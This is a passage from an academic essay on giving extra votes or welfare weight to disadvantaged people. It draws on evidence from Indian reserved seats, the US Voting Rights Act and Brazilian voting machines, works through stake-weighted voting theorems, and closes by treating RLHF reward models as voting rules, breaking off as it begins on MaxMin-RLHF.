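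Mráz's version also has a condition that would exclude some disadvantaged people. It covers only unequal opportunities that respond to *politically arbitrary* characteristics, such as race or gender, meaning that a person without the characteristic would not have the worse opportunity. Suppose past discrimination has left a minority with less education, and people with little education have less influence whatever their race. The inequality is then correlated with race but may not respond to it, and on his account it would not justify a racial quota unless a lack of education is itself an arbitrary source of disadvantage. Mráz gives no general account of what makes a characteristic arbitrary, so someone who wanted to reserve council seats for benefit claimants would have to show that being poor is arbitrary, as race and gender are.

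People can also learn things from their position in society. Guerrero draws on *standpoint theory*, the view that what a person can notice and explain depends partly on her social position. Ana may not know how to design a benefits system, but she can tell whether it has improved under the current council and which instructions claimants will misunderstand. Dong and colleagues' survey of claimants and non-claimants only partly supports this idea, because it tested knowledge of other people's preferences, not of which policies work.

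Here Guerrero's reasoning resembles Mill's, but he disagrees with Mill about who knows best. He claims only that the least powerful may be somewhat better placed to judge issues that mainly affect them. That would justify a stronger vote for Ana on the benefits office but not on defence or monetary policy, so it fits stake-weighted voting better than the fixed vote strengths in Guerrero's own scheme. He answers the objection that poorly educated voters know too little about politics by citing evidence that citizens with more political knowledge are also more partisan and more prone to motivated reasoning. He adds that politicians who needed poor people's votes would have a strong incentive to inform them and to improve public education. That incentive would be real, but candidates could also try to win poor people's votes by misleading them.

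The argument from knowledge could hold even if the worse off gained nothing, as long as someone else did. Suppose Ana and other claimants know that the software misreads irregular earnings and that the city will lose hundreds of appeals. If their votes stop the contract, taxpayers save money, and the decision is better even if the claimants gain nothing.

Bengtson's thought experiment mentions compensation. A society that has wronged a group, for instance by excluding its members from politics, might owe them political influence as a remedy in kind, even if that influence did not raise their incomes. But Ana may be badly off because of an illness that is nobody's fault. She would then have no claim to compensation for injustice, while a wealthy member of a wronged group might have one. And if the wrong was taking people's land or wages, a vote with almost no chance of changing an election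 is poor compensation compared with money.

### Reserved seats in India

The argument from interests needs evidence that political power improves disadvantaged people's lives. The closest evidence comes from studies of reserved seats and effective access to the ballot, though nobody in these studies had more votes than anyone else.

India reserves seats for the Scheduled Castes, groups at the bottom of the caste system, and for the Scheduled Tribes, many of whom live in remote rural areas. Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale (2020), in *Does Political Affirmative Action Work, and for Whom?*, studied a particularly strong quota. From 2000, a national law reserved all local council chairs and at least half the council seats in Scheduled Areas for the Scheduled Tribes. They assembled data on 217,144 villages and compared those just inside the areas' borders with those just outside. Villages on the two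 sides had been very similar before the quota, so the quota probably caused any later differences.

Gulzar and colleagues looked at a national programme that guarantees every rural household 100 days of minimum-wage work a year. According to their January 2020 working paper, people from the Scheduled Tribes received 24.1 per cent more workdays inside the areas in 2013. The researchers found no evidence of a change for the Scheduled Castes, and people outside both groups received 12.5 per cent fewer workdays. The programme delivered no less work overall, and rural roads and public services improved. In the published article, the researchers add that the quota brought each group's benefits closer to its share of the population.

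Two details suggest that political power was responsible. The effects were largest where the tribes were a small share of the population and would have had little bargaining power without the quota. They were also largest just after the first election under the quota.

Quotas have helped less where they were weaker. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, studied reserved presidencies of village councils. They point out that Indian parties often include several castes, so a president from a disadvantaged caste may direct benefits to party supporters instead of to her own group. Gulzar and colleagues list this among the studies that found no overall effect on the groups a quota was meant to help. They note that many of these quotas, unlike the permanent one in the Scheduled Areas, rotate between villages, which gives a president less reason to build support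 among voters from her own group.

Village councils also reserve some leadership posts for women. Officials assigned these posts at random, so researchers can measure the effect by comparing reserved with unreserved councils. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo did this in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) and found that women leaders spent more on projects that village women considered important. However, these leaders were less wealthy, educated and experienced by most measures, according to *Social Identity*, Anderson and Francois' summary of this literature. Bose and Das (2014) used random assignment in 5,987 village councils in Uttar Pradesh and found that more women joined the workforce and more people asked for public work where a woman led the council. They found no evidence that the work was better distributed.

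State-level studies in India find that reserved assembly seats have different effects for the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes. Rohini Pande (2003) used state data from 1960 to 1992 to relate government policy to the share of reserved seats. According to *From quotas to classrooms*, by Owens, Upward and Vinod, she found that a 1 per cent increase in seats for the Scheduled Castes raised job quotas by 0.6 per cent but did not affect targeted spending. The same increase for the Scheduled Tribes raised welfare spending on them by 0.8 percentage points but did not affect job quotas. Using a similar method, Aimee Chin and Nishith Prakash found that seats for the Scheduled Tribes reduced poverty but seats for the Scheduled Castes did not. Another similar study linked more seats for the Scheduled Castes to an increase in child labour, possibly because resources moved into activities that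 needed more workers.

Owens and colleagues' own study concerns seats reserved for the Scheduled Castes. In each district, the constituencies where these castes make up the largest share of the population are reserved, so the researchers could compare constituencies just above and just below the cut-off. They found no significant difference in overall development, even after legislators gained more access to local development funds, which agrees with Francesca Jensenius's earlier results for 1971 to 2001. But they found that after a 2010 law required private schools to offer free places to poor and minority children, reserving a constituency raised private school enrolment by 1.6 percentage points among all children and by 0.8 points among children from the Scheduled Castes.

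Jensenius explains the lack of a wider effect by noting that national parties choose the candidates for these seats and that most of the voters belong to other castes. A legislator from the Scheduled Castes therefore has to please the same people as any other legislator. Unlike reserved seats, which change who can win, extra votes change whom the winner has to please, so the disappointing results for reserved seats do not count heavily against Guerrero's scheme.

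Some evidence suggests that it matters whom politicians have to please. In India, some parties organise specifically around the interests of low-caste voters, and they emerged partly because those voters thought the quotas inadequate. In *Essays on Political and Economic Inequality*, Aneja (2019), working with S. K. Ritadhi, used close elections to show that low-caste households obtained more subsidised food where these parties' candidates had won.

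### Access to the vote in the United States and Brazil

Before 1965, officials in much of the American South kept most Black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act banned racial discrimination in voting everywhere, but its strictest provisions, in Section 5, covered only certain states and counties, mainly in the South. Federal authorities registered voters in these places, which needed federal approval to change their election rules. More than 1.5 million Black southerners registered within seven years, as Aneja (2021) notes in *Voting for Welfare*.

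In a chapter of Aneja's *Essays*, Abhay Aneja and Carlos Avenancio-León compared pairs of neighbouring counties, only one of which was under the strict provisions. Between 1950 and 1980, the act reduced the wage gap between Black and White workers by about 5.5 percentage points. Most of the change came from higher Black wages, and overall employment did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Government jobs were one reason wages rose. Black workers in the covered counties became 2 to 4 per cent more likely to hold one relative to White workers, and Black public employees earned about 20 per cent more than Black workers in private firms. Private employers competing with the government for Black workers then had to pay more too.

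Congress passed several other civil rights laws in the same decade, but they applied equally across the country, so they cannot easily explain a difference between neighbours. The researchers also found similar effects within North Carolina, where the strict provisions covered about half the counties, and after Congress extended coverage to more than 200 counties in the Southwest and Texas in 1975. They think Black political power also helped to enforce anti-discrimination law, so part of the 5.5 points may reflect the combined effect of votes and other civil rights laws. In his later article, Aneja links the act to sizeable reductions in Black poverty.

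Electronic voting machines had a comparable effect in Brazil. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), Thomas Fujiwara studied their introduction. Poorer and less educated people found them easier to use than paper ballots. According to Aneja's summary, making voting easier for the poor shifted government spending towards health care, which particularly benefited them.

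In both countries, people went from having no usable vote to having one, whereas extra votes would take Ana from one vote to two or three. If politicians pursue whoever holds the most votes, each additional vote should be worth about as much to her as the one before. But if a vote helps mainly by making legislators aware of her, as in Turner's reading of Mill, most of the benefit comes from the first vote. The American and Brazilian results are consistent with either view. To decide between them, researchers would need to follow people who already had a vote and then received more.

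## When the two give the same result and when they differ

The studies of quotas and voting rights leave open whether extra votes would have the same effect as extra welfare weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer part of this question in *Democracy and Proportionality*. They prove that if a community weights votes by stakes in a particular way, and everyone votes for their own interest, the vote always agrees with a prioritarian sum.

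### The theorem

Write I(x) for a person's wellbeing under option x, and let f be the prioritarian's function, such as the square root. When the community chooses between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Each person votes for the option that is better for them, and the option whose votes have more total weight wins. According to the theorem, this weighted majority ranks every pair of options in the same order as the sum of f over everyone.

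To prove this, we subtract the total weight of the votes for y from the total weight of the votes for x. Someone who is better off under x votes for x with weight f(I(x)) − f(I(y)). Someone who is better off under y votes for y with weight f(I(y)) − f(I(x)), and subtracting this is the same as adding f(I(x)) − f(I(y)). Anyone equally well off under both has a weight of zero. The result is therefore f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) added up over everybody, which is the prioritarian sum for x minus the prioritarian sum for y. So x wins the vote exactly when it has the higher prioritarian sum.

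In the city, Ana's weight is |4 − 1| = 3, and Ben and Cal each have a weight of |8 − 9| = 1. Y would win by two to one with equal votes, but X wins by three to two with these weights. The winning margin of 1 equals the difference between the sums of square roots, which are 20 for X and 19 for Y.

The proof requires f to be increasing, but it doesn't require f to be concave. If f is wellbeing itself, the weights are 15, 17 and 17, and Y wins by 34 to 15, as it does in the plain sum. The priority for the worse off comes entirely from the concavity of f, which can make that priority any finite strength. The theorem therefore doesn't cover leximin, which puts no limit on the priority. As with prioritarianism, the weights also depend on where zero is set, so adding 20 points to every figure in the table makes Y win both the vote and the sum.

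Voters need a new weight for every pair of options. Suppose the city considers a third option, V, which tunes the software to claims like Ben's in a way that leaves Cal worse off.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 16 | 64 | 64 | 20 |
| Option Y | 1 | 81 | 81 | 19 |
| Option V | 4 | 100 | 36 | 18 |

With equal votes, Y beats X, X beats V, and V beats Y, each by two to one. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which every option loses to some other option and majority rule cannot name a winner. With stake weights, X beats Y by 3 to 2, X beats V by 4 to 2, and Y beats V by 3 to 2. A cycle is impossible here because the option with the higher sum wins each weighted vote, and sums can always be ranked. Ana's weight is 3 on X against Y, 2 on X against V, and 1 on Y against V, so a single figure for her stake in the benefits office would not work.

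Equal votes can also produce a package of decisions that nobody wants. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, imagines a pub whose customers form three factions of about the same size. One desperately wants to watch the football, one strongly opposes an entrance fee, and one is allergic to smoke. On each issue, the other two factions slightly prefer the opposite. After three votes, the pub shows golf, charges for entry and allows smoking, so all the customers stay at home. Suppose a faction loses 10 points if it loses its own issue and gains 1 point for each other issue it wins. Each faction then ends up 8 points down. If votes had been weighted by stakes, each faction would have won its own issue by 10 to 2.

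### Why the city would still need a vote

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a city can set the weights without knowing which option is best, in reply to the objection that a city able to calculate the weights would seem to know this already. Stakes measure how much a decision matters to a person, not which option is better for them. For example, a city may know that the choice between two wheelchair ramp designs will matter a great deal to wheelchair users and hardly at all to other people, without knowing which design suits the users. It can set the weights in advance, but it still needs people's votes to help it choose the design.

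The reply works for the ramp but not for an official who took Ana's weight of 3 from the table. That official already knows that 16 belongs to X and 1 to Y, and could announce the result without a ballot. The vote adds information if the official knows only that Ana depends on the benefits office and that one of the options would leave her much worse off, but not which one. Her file may not show whether her earnings are of the kind the software misreads. So the case for stake-weighted voting is strongest where officials know roughly who is affected but little about how.

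Once the weights are fixed, voters have no reason to misreport which of two options they prefer, because voting for the one they like less can only help it win. They do have a reason to try to influence the weights beforehand.

Voting weight also differs from power, the ability to change the result. Ana has three votes and Ben and Cal have two between them, so she settles the matter alone. Someone with one vote who faces three people with two votes each can never change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that the theorem makes weights, rather than power in this sense, proportional to stakes. They add that the two hardly differ in a large electorate. In a small committee they differ a lot, and Ben could fairly say that his vote had no chance of changing the result.

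### Four cases that separate them

The theorem assumes that people vote for their own interests, that everyone votes, and that the weights track how each decision affects each person. Dropping these assumptions one at a time gives four cases that test what a system that favours someone is doing. In the table below, "fixed votes" means that Ana has three votes on every decision and Ben and Cal have one each. The stake weights and the sums both use square roots.

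| Case | Equal votes | Fixed votes | Stake-weighted votes | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Y, 2–1 | X, 3–2 | X, 3–2 | X, 20–19 |
| Contradiction: Ana votes for Y | Y, 3–0 | Y, 5–0 | Y, 5–0 | X, 20–19 |
| No stake: P or Q | Q, 2–1 | P, 3–2 | Q, 2–0 | Q, 22–20 |
| Improvement: Ana is now well off | Y, 2–1 | X, 3–2 | Y, 2–1 | Y, 27–26 |
| Silence: Ana gives no input | Y, 2–0 | Y, 2–0 | Y, 2–0 | X, 20–19 |

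In the contradiction case, Ana votes for Y although it would leave her at 1. All three voters now support Y, so X loses whether she has one vote or a hundred. Her wellbeing under each option is the same as before, so the sums still favour X. The test is to change the favoured person's stated opinion while keeping the facts about her life fixed. If the result follows her opinion, she has extra voice; otherwise, the system is weighting her wellbeing.

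Officials may, however, treat Ana's vote as evidence. On hearing that she wants Y, they might decide that their estimate of 1 was too low and raise it to 5, which puts Y ahead in the sum as well. Her opinion then changes the result only by changing the estimate. Other evidence, such as a doctor's report or a year of missed payments, could change the estimate back, but it could not outweigh a ballot.

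The better response to the contradiction depends on why Ana voted as she did. If she misread the leaflet and the city follows her vote, she loses 15 points she never meant to give up. If she understood the options and put faster service for everyone ahead of her own convenience, the city would be ignoring a decision she was entitled to make if it overruled her for her own good.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey are not worried about voters who care about the social good as well as their own situation, because they expect such votes, on the whole, to add to the majority for good options. If Ben votes for X out of concern for claimants, he adds to its majority, and the weighted count becomes four to one. Ana's self-sacrificing vote for Y, however, counts against X. Berndt Rasmussen extends the argument for weighted majority to voters who aim at the common good and, in a weaker form, to voters who are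 not fully competent.

If voters do consider other people's interests, they may not need unequal votes. Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers having each citizen weigh everyone's claims by how much the decision affects them, then cast an ordinary vote. If Ben and Cal did this with the square-root stakes, each would find a weight of 3 for X and 2 for Y, and X would win by three equal votes to none. The method gives Ana no extra voice, but it depends on Ben and Cal knowing her stake and being willing to act on it. Dong and colleagues' survey found that people who have never claimed benefits tend to misjudge what claimants want.

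For the no-stake case, suppose a city is choosing between two systems for parking permits. System P gives Ana 16, Ben 64 and Cal 64, and system Q gives them 16, 81 and 81. Ana has no car, but she favors P because she thinks a city should not make residents use an app. With her three fixed votes, she imposes P, which leaves Ben and Cal 17 points worse off each and makes no one better off. Under stake weights her vote has no weight and Q wins, as it does in the sum. If someone keeps her extra influence on a question that does not affect her interests, that influence belongs to her as a person or as a member of a group, whatever is being decided.

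Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, people with no stake in a decision have no formal part in it, so Ana has no vote on parking permits. This seems sensible for parking but less so for a law on cruelty to animals, where many citizens have strong and perhaps correct judgments but nothing of their own at stake. Supporters of stake-weighting can reply that taking part in public decisions is one of a person's interests. A citizen would then have some stake in every decision her community makes, but this would move the weights back towards equality and could give Ana a small vote on the permits.

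In the improvement case, Ana recovers her health and finds good work, so that she would have 100 points under X and 81 under Y. She would now lose 19 points in the move to Y, up from 15, but her square-root weight falls from 3 to 1, because |10 − 9| = 1. Both the stake-weighted vote and the sum now favour Y. If she still holds three fixed votes, however, she can impose X, under which she would be the best off of the three. Raising a favoured person's wellbeing while changing nothing else therefore shows whether the favour depends on her being worse off. Fixed votes and Guerrero's power scores change only when an official reviews them, whereas the curve of f reduces her weight automatically, provided that someone keeps the wellbeing figures up to date.

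In the silence case, Ana is ill on polling day, or too young to vote, or cannot get the website to work. Ben and Cal's votes then decide the result for Y under every voting scheme, and Ana's extra votes do not help her because nobody casts them. The sum still favours X. So the remaining test is whether a person still has any influence over the result when her input is removed.

Abstention can help the people with most to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a high-stakes minority of 40 per cent that would lose an equal vote if everyone took part, but can win if enough of the indifferent majority stay at home. If the whole minority votes, it wins once majority turnout drops below two thirds. But badly off people often vote less than others, as in Sen's example of African Americans, and then abstention works against them.

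Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for people who cannot represent themselves. A trustee for a person with a severe cognitive disability would cast as many votes as the person's stakes justify. On the main political questions, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the whole electorate represent children rather than give parents extra votes, because they doubt that parents know better than other citizens what serves children's long-term political interests. A good trustee for Ana would vote for X, and the vote would again agree with the sum. But the trustee has to judge what is good for her, much as the official did when filling in the table, and can make the same mistakes.

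Across the four cases, stake-weighted votes match the sum in the no-stake and improvement cases and depart from it in the contradiction and silence cases. They take the size of Ana's influence from her wellbeing, and its direction from her ballot. Fixed votes depart from the sum in all four. (Leximin agrees with the sum of square roots in every row of the table.)

### Could extra votes leave Ana worse off?

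Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that a scheme like Brighouse and Fleurbaey's may harm the people who receive the extra votes. They imagine a disadvantaged voter who reasons well but has a mistaken idea of social justice. He uses his heavier vote to elect a president who shares the mistake, and her policies make him worse off. The scheme then gives him an even heavier vote, which improves her chances of re-election, and the cycle repeats.

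The theorem's formula allows such a loop. When Ana has 16 points, a proposal that would take away one point gives her a square-root weight of about 0.13. When she has 1 point, the same loss gives her a weight of 1, nearly eight times as much. If she keeps voting for the party that brought her down from 16 to 1, the scheme increases the effect of her mistake.

However, a mistaken vote does harm only if it changes the result. In the city, Ben and Cal both vote for Y, so Y wins under equal votes whatever Ana does. If she has three votes, X wins when she votes for her interest, and the result stays the same when she doesn't. Extra votes can leave her worse off only when other people vote for what is good for her. If Ben and Cal both support X for her sake and she votes for Y, X wins by two to one under equal votes, but Y wins if she has three votes. The loop is therefore most plausible in a society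 where better-off people care about the interests of the worse off and judge them correctly more often than the worse off do themselves.

A single election in which Ana votes against her own interest does not show that the scheme is a bad one. Over many decisions with similar stakes, extra weight pushes outcomes in her favour on average if she votes for her own interest more than half the time. If the stakes vary, the decisions where she does so must account for more than half of the total stakes. This standard is not demanding for someone who deals with the benefits office every week, but it is harder to meet in a presidential election, where she has to trace falling wages or longer queues to one policy among hundreds.

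Experience might also break the loop. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that well-designed public deliberation can correct mistaken beliefs about what policies do. This would help a voter who thought that Y came with a staffed helpline, but it would help less in Angell and Huseby's example, where the voter is wrong about justice. He may take his losses as a sign that the reforms have not gone far enough. Capping the weight of any vote would slow the loop, but weighted voting would then no longer exactly match the prioritarian sum.

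Angell and Huseby conclude that anyone who wants to avoid such results must know the direction of people's interests and act on it. They are right that nothing less guarantees a just outcome. But a city that did this would be ranking outcomes by wellbeing instead of holding a vote, so their argument is a reason to choose extra welfare weight if the result is all that matters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey have other grounds for weighted votes that voters' mistakes do not undermine, including the disrespect they see in letting people with little at stake rule over people with a great deal at stake.

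Angell and Huseby's own proposal, the *Independent Proportionality Criterion*, weights each vote by how much the decision affects the voter's interests, without considering social justice. They base the criterion on self-rule, so a foolish vote is not an objection to it. But they also think that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, and that these people often have stronger interests as a result. Someone who voted away part of her autonomy could therefore gain a heavier vote under their criterion too.

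### Does the scheme ignore how much a decision affects people?

Angell and Huseby also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by how far a person is from the position that justice entitles her to, and so leave out how the decision affects her. Angell and Huseby give two examples. In the first, a decision could overturn a woman's life plans and would barely affect a man, but he is slightly worse off than he ought to be. Under this definition, they say, his stake would be larger. In the second, the two people are equally well off, and the decision affects one hugely and the other barely. Their stakes would then be equal, according to Angell and Huseby.

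Neither verdict follows from the theorem's formula, because a person's weight in it is the difference between how good the two options are for her. If they are equally good for her, her weight is zero, however unjust her situation. For example, if two people are both at 64 points and a proposal would lower the first to 25 and the second to 63, their square-root weights are 3 and about 0.06, so the first person's vote is nearly 50 times as heavy. If the second person instead started at 49 and would fall to 48, his weight would rise only to about 0.07.

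The misreading probably comes from a later part of *Democracy and Proportionality*, where Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie stakes to a theory of social justice and discuss giving more power to the poor. But even there, they refer to how much a decision changes a person's advantage, not to how advantaged the person is. Angell and Huseby's examples do count against fixed extra votes, because if Ana has three votes for being poor, she also has three votes on the parking permits.

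A narrower version of their complaint still holds. With square roots, a one-point loss that takes Ana from 1 to 0 has a weight of 1, the same as a 17-point loss that takes Ben from 81 to 64, although the decision affects Ben far more in the ordinary sense of the word. Angell and Huseby hold that how much a decision affects someone and how well off she is are separate matters, and the formula merges them into one number, as prioritarians intend. Someone who wants votes to reflect only the size of the effect on wellbeing should use plain differences in wellbeing and accept that Y wins.

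### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for the scaled-down desires that Sen described in people who live with lasting deprivation. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call them a particularly difficult case and give the example of women who expressly support decisions that confirm their own subordination. They ask what the proper democratic attitude to such votes is, but leave the question open.

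Adaptation can lead a person to vote for the option that is worse for her. After years of caseworkers losing her forms, Ana may expect nothing from human help and vote for Y because a quick refusal at least ends the waiting. This is the contradiction case, caused here by adaptation, and the more votes Ana has, the more support she gives to the arrangement that failed her. Unlike someone who misread a leaflet, she may not change her mind after reading an accurate description of both options.

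Extra welfare weight is also vulnerable to misleading information, because satisfaction surveys can mislead the city just as star ratings can mislead a developer. Suppose Ana rates her life at 36 under X and 25 under Y, when the true levels are 16 and 1. Her square-root weight drops from 3 to 1. The sums become 22 for X and 23 for Y, so the city automates the office although Ana prefers X. Three fixed votes would then protect her better than the prioritarian sum, because they do not shrink when she plays down her troubles.

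A measure that relies less on satisfaction, such as whether Ana can pay her rent and see a doctor, is harder to distort in this way. But someone has to choose what it includes and decide whether a person's contentment is a sign of adaptation or a reasonable view of her own life. An official making that decision will be tempted to call Ana's opinion adaptive if they dislike it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey count recognition as an autonomous person, and the chance to conduct one's own life, among the interests that a theory of justice should protect, so they treat being overruled as a loss. The city's figures can include this loss. Suppose all three residents vote for Y, the city imposes X, and only Ana minds being overruled. If being overruled lowers her level by fewer than 7 points, X still has the larger sum of square roots. At exactly 7 points, her level under X is 9 and the sums tie at 19.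 Any larger loss makes it better to respect her vote. The loss is hard to measure, but including it at least prevents the city from assuming that it is zero.

### One weight for many options

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires a separate weight for every pair of options, which soon becomes impractical, since ten options make 45 pairs. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) studies what happens if each voter has a single weight for the whole election.

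Their leading example draws on a dispute about taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Suppose a town of 100 people has 10 renters at risk of losing their homes and 90 homeowners. Each renter gains 100 points if the town allows the buildings, and each homeowner gains 1 point if it doesn't. Allowing the buildings is therefore worth 1,000 points, and blocking them is worth 90. With equal votes, the homeowners block the buildings by 90 to 10. If votes count in proportion to each person's stake, the buildings win by 1,000 to 90.

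Flanigan and colleagues judge a voting rule by its *distortion*, the total welfare of the best option divided by that of the winner, in the worst case that the voters' rankings allow. Without information about stakes, every rule that doesn't use a lottery has unlimited distortion, because the renters' 100 could just as well be a million. If the community weights each vote by the gap between the voter's best and worst options, and elects the option with the largest weighted total of first choices, the distortion is at most m, the number of options. No rule without a lottery can get below m − 1, whatever single measure of stakes it uses. A rule that chooses partly by lottery can reduce the distortion to roughly the square root of m.

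The loss arises because each person has only one weight. Suppose two equally large groups each have a favourite that the other group finds worthless, and both like a compromise almost as much as their favourite. Everyone has the same stakes, so the weights have no effect, and one of the favourites wins and produces about half the welfare the compromise would have. With pairwise weights, the compromise would have won. Many other familiar rules do worse even when stakes are known, because they can elect an option that nobody ranks first and that may be worth nothing to anyone.

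Rough estimates of stakes are still useful, though the guarantee they give can be weak. If officials overstate some voters' stakes by up to a factor of δ, the distortion grows by at most the same factor. With three options and estimates that may be three times too high, the winner is still guaranteed at least a ninth of the best total.

Welfare in these results is the plain sum of wellbeing, so the method favours people with much to gain or lose, whether they are rich or poor. The renters benefit because their homes are at stake. To favour people because they are worse off, the community could replace each wellbeing figure with its square root before measuring stakes. The same bounds would then apply to the prioritarian sum, since the proofs work for any non-negative figures.

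Flanigan and colleagues also consider what to do when nobody can estimate stakes or defend unequal weights in public. They suggest holding several elections together and giving every voter the same total voting power to divide among the elections. Voters will tend to use more of it where they have more at stake, and under simple assumptions about their behavior, they divide it in proportion to their stakes.

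A budget of this kind shows which issues matter most to a person, but not whether they matter more to her than to other people. Ana may depend on the city for her income, housing and bus, while Ben has little at stake in any of them. Both have the same budget, but Ana has to spread hers over three urgent issues. To address this, the researchers propose choosing the issues so that everyone's total stakes are similar, for example by pairing the design of public transport with the repair of potholes. A balancing issue may be hard to find in a case like Ana's, because Ben would need to have as much at stake in it as she has in all the others.

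### Fair welfare and fair power in committees

Elections that fill several seats raise the same conflict in another form. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) compares two rules from the 1890s for electing a committee when each voter can approve any number of candidates. A voter's "welfare" here is the number of elected members she approves.

Thorvald Thiele's rule is meant to distribute welfare fairly. The first committee member a voter approves of adds 1 to the committee's score, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on, and the committee with the highest total across all voters wins. Because each further member adds less, the rule works like a prioritarian sum. Edvard Phragmén's rule is meant to distribute power fairly. Voters all earn imaginary money at the same steady rate. As soon as a candidate's supporters together have enough to buy a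 seat at its fixed price, they buy it for the candidate and their balances return to zero.

Peters and Skowron show the difference with six voters and twelve seats. Three voters agree on three candidates, and each of them also approves one candidate whom nobody else supports. The other three voters each approve three candidates whom nobody else supports. Phragmén's rule gives each half of the electorate six seats. The like-minded voters' six seats go to their three joint candidates and their three individual ones, so each of these voters has four approved members, while each of the others has two. Thiele's rule elects the three joint candidates and all nine candidates of the other voters, so everyone has three approved members, but half the voters fill nine of the twelve seats. The total number of approvals is 18 under both rules.

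No adjustment to Thiele's scoring would remove the conflict. Peters and Skowron prove that no rule that chooses committees using only the voters' welfare numbers can meet their conditions for fair power. For one of these conditions, they construct two elections, each with eight voters and twenty seats. In the first, fair power requires a committee that gives every voter six approved members. In the second, four of the voters approve many of the same candidates, so their half of the seats can give each of them more approved members. Fair power then requires seven approved members for each of these four voters and five for each of the others. Both distributions are possible in both elections. A rule based only on the welfare numbers has to prefer the same distribution each time, so it must violate the condition in one of the elections.

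Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem avoids this conflict by letting people's power vary with their stakes, whereas Phragmén's rule keeps power equal. Thiele's rule gives priority to voters who approve of few of the elected members, but these voters need not be badly off in any other respect. For example, if Ben has unusual tastes in councillors and Ana likes the popular ones, the extra seat goes to a councillor Ben likes.

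## AI training that aims at the least satisfied group

Some methods for training AI models resemble Thiele's rule. They favour the group of raters least satisfied with the model's answers, using formulas their designers borrowed from welfare economics.

### The default: Borda count

The usual method fits one reward model to everybody's clicks, and the model's input includes the question and the answer but not who clicked. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the clicks but is missing from the input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants whose maker asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot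 mention the grant less often. The richer students gain a little, while the poorer ones may not find out how they could afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer wins a comparison with another answer. This is majority rule when there are only two answers, but with more, the result also depends on which other answers are in the pool.

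Suppose Ben and Cal prefer the instant decision Y to the caseworker's reply X, and the language model also writes two vague replies that they like less than either. Ana ranks X first, then the two vague replies, and Y last. If each rater compares every pair once, X wins seven of its nine comparisons and Y wins six, so X gets the higher score although two of the three raters prefer Y to X. Without the vague replies, Y would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, concludes that every training objective of this kind implies a rule for collective decisions, and that the usual objective has the known failures of Borda count.

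The reward model can also miss important differences between options. In the earlier cycle of X, Y and V, each option wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. Their plain sums of wellbeing were 144, 163 and 140, but a developer who had only the clicks would have no reason to prefer one over another.

Ordinary training weights people by how many comparisons they supply. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reward model fits an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. A rater who makes 500 comparisons counts fifty times as much as one who makes ten, and a user who never rates anything doesn't count. Nobody has to choose these weights, because they follow from whom the developer recruited and how long each person kept rating.

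### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the usual method trains the model to please a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's clicks. To assess how well this serves real users, they use distortion, the same measure as Flanigan and colleagues, but apply it to the average utility that the trained model delivers. Utility is how much a user values an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

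They assume each user clicks somewhat at random, following the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference replaced by β times the difference in how much that user values the two answers. The larger β is, the more reliably users click the answer they value more.

The randomness is useful because noisy clicks carry some information about how strongly people feel, which perfectly reliable clicks do not. Suppose the richer 80 per cent of the college applicants prefer other content to the grant information by 0.1, and the poorer 20 per cent prefer the grant information by 1. The average user is better off with the grant information, but it would get only 20 per cent of the clicks if everyone always clicked their favourite. With β at 10 it gets about 42 per cent, and with β at 1 it gets about 53 per cent. This happens because the richer students barely care and often click either answer, while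 the poorer students click their favourite more consistently.

They do not carry enough. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10, so when β is 10 even the best method may deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility. That method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. For large β, the worst case under the usual method is at least about twice as bad, and it can be far worse when the usual penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one.

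These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The benchmark is also the plain average, so even a method with no distortion would give no priority to the worse off. Siththaranjan and colleagues reach the related conclusion, without assuming random clicks, that comparisons alone cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average utility, however many the developer collects. They warn developers not to treat a reward model's scores as expected utilities. This warning matters for the methods that follow because they use such scores, or similar quantities, in welfare formulas.

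### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model must serve some groups badly. A group's shortfall has a lower bound that rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls. Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages.

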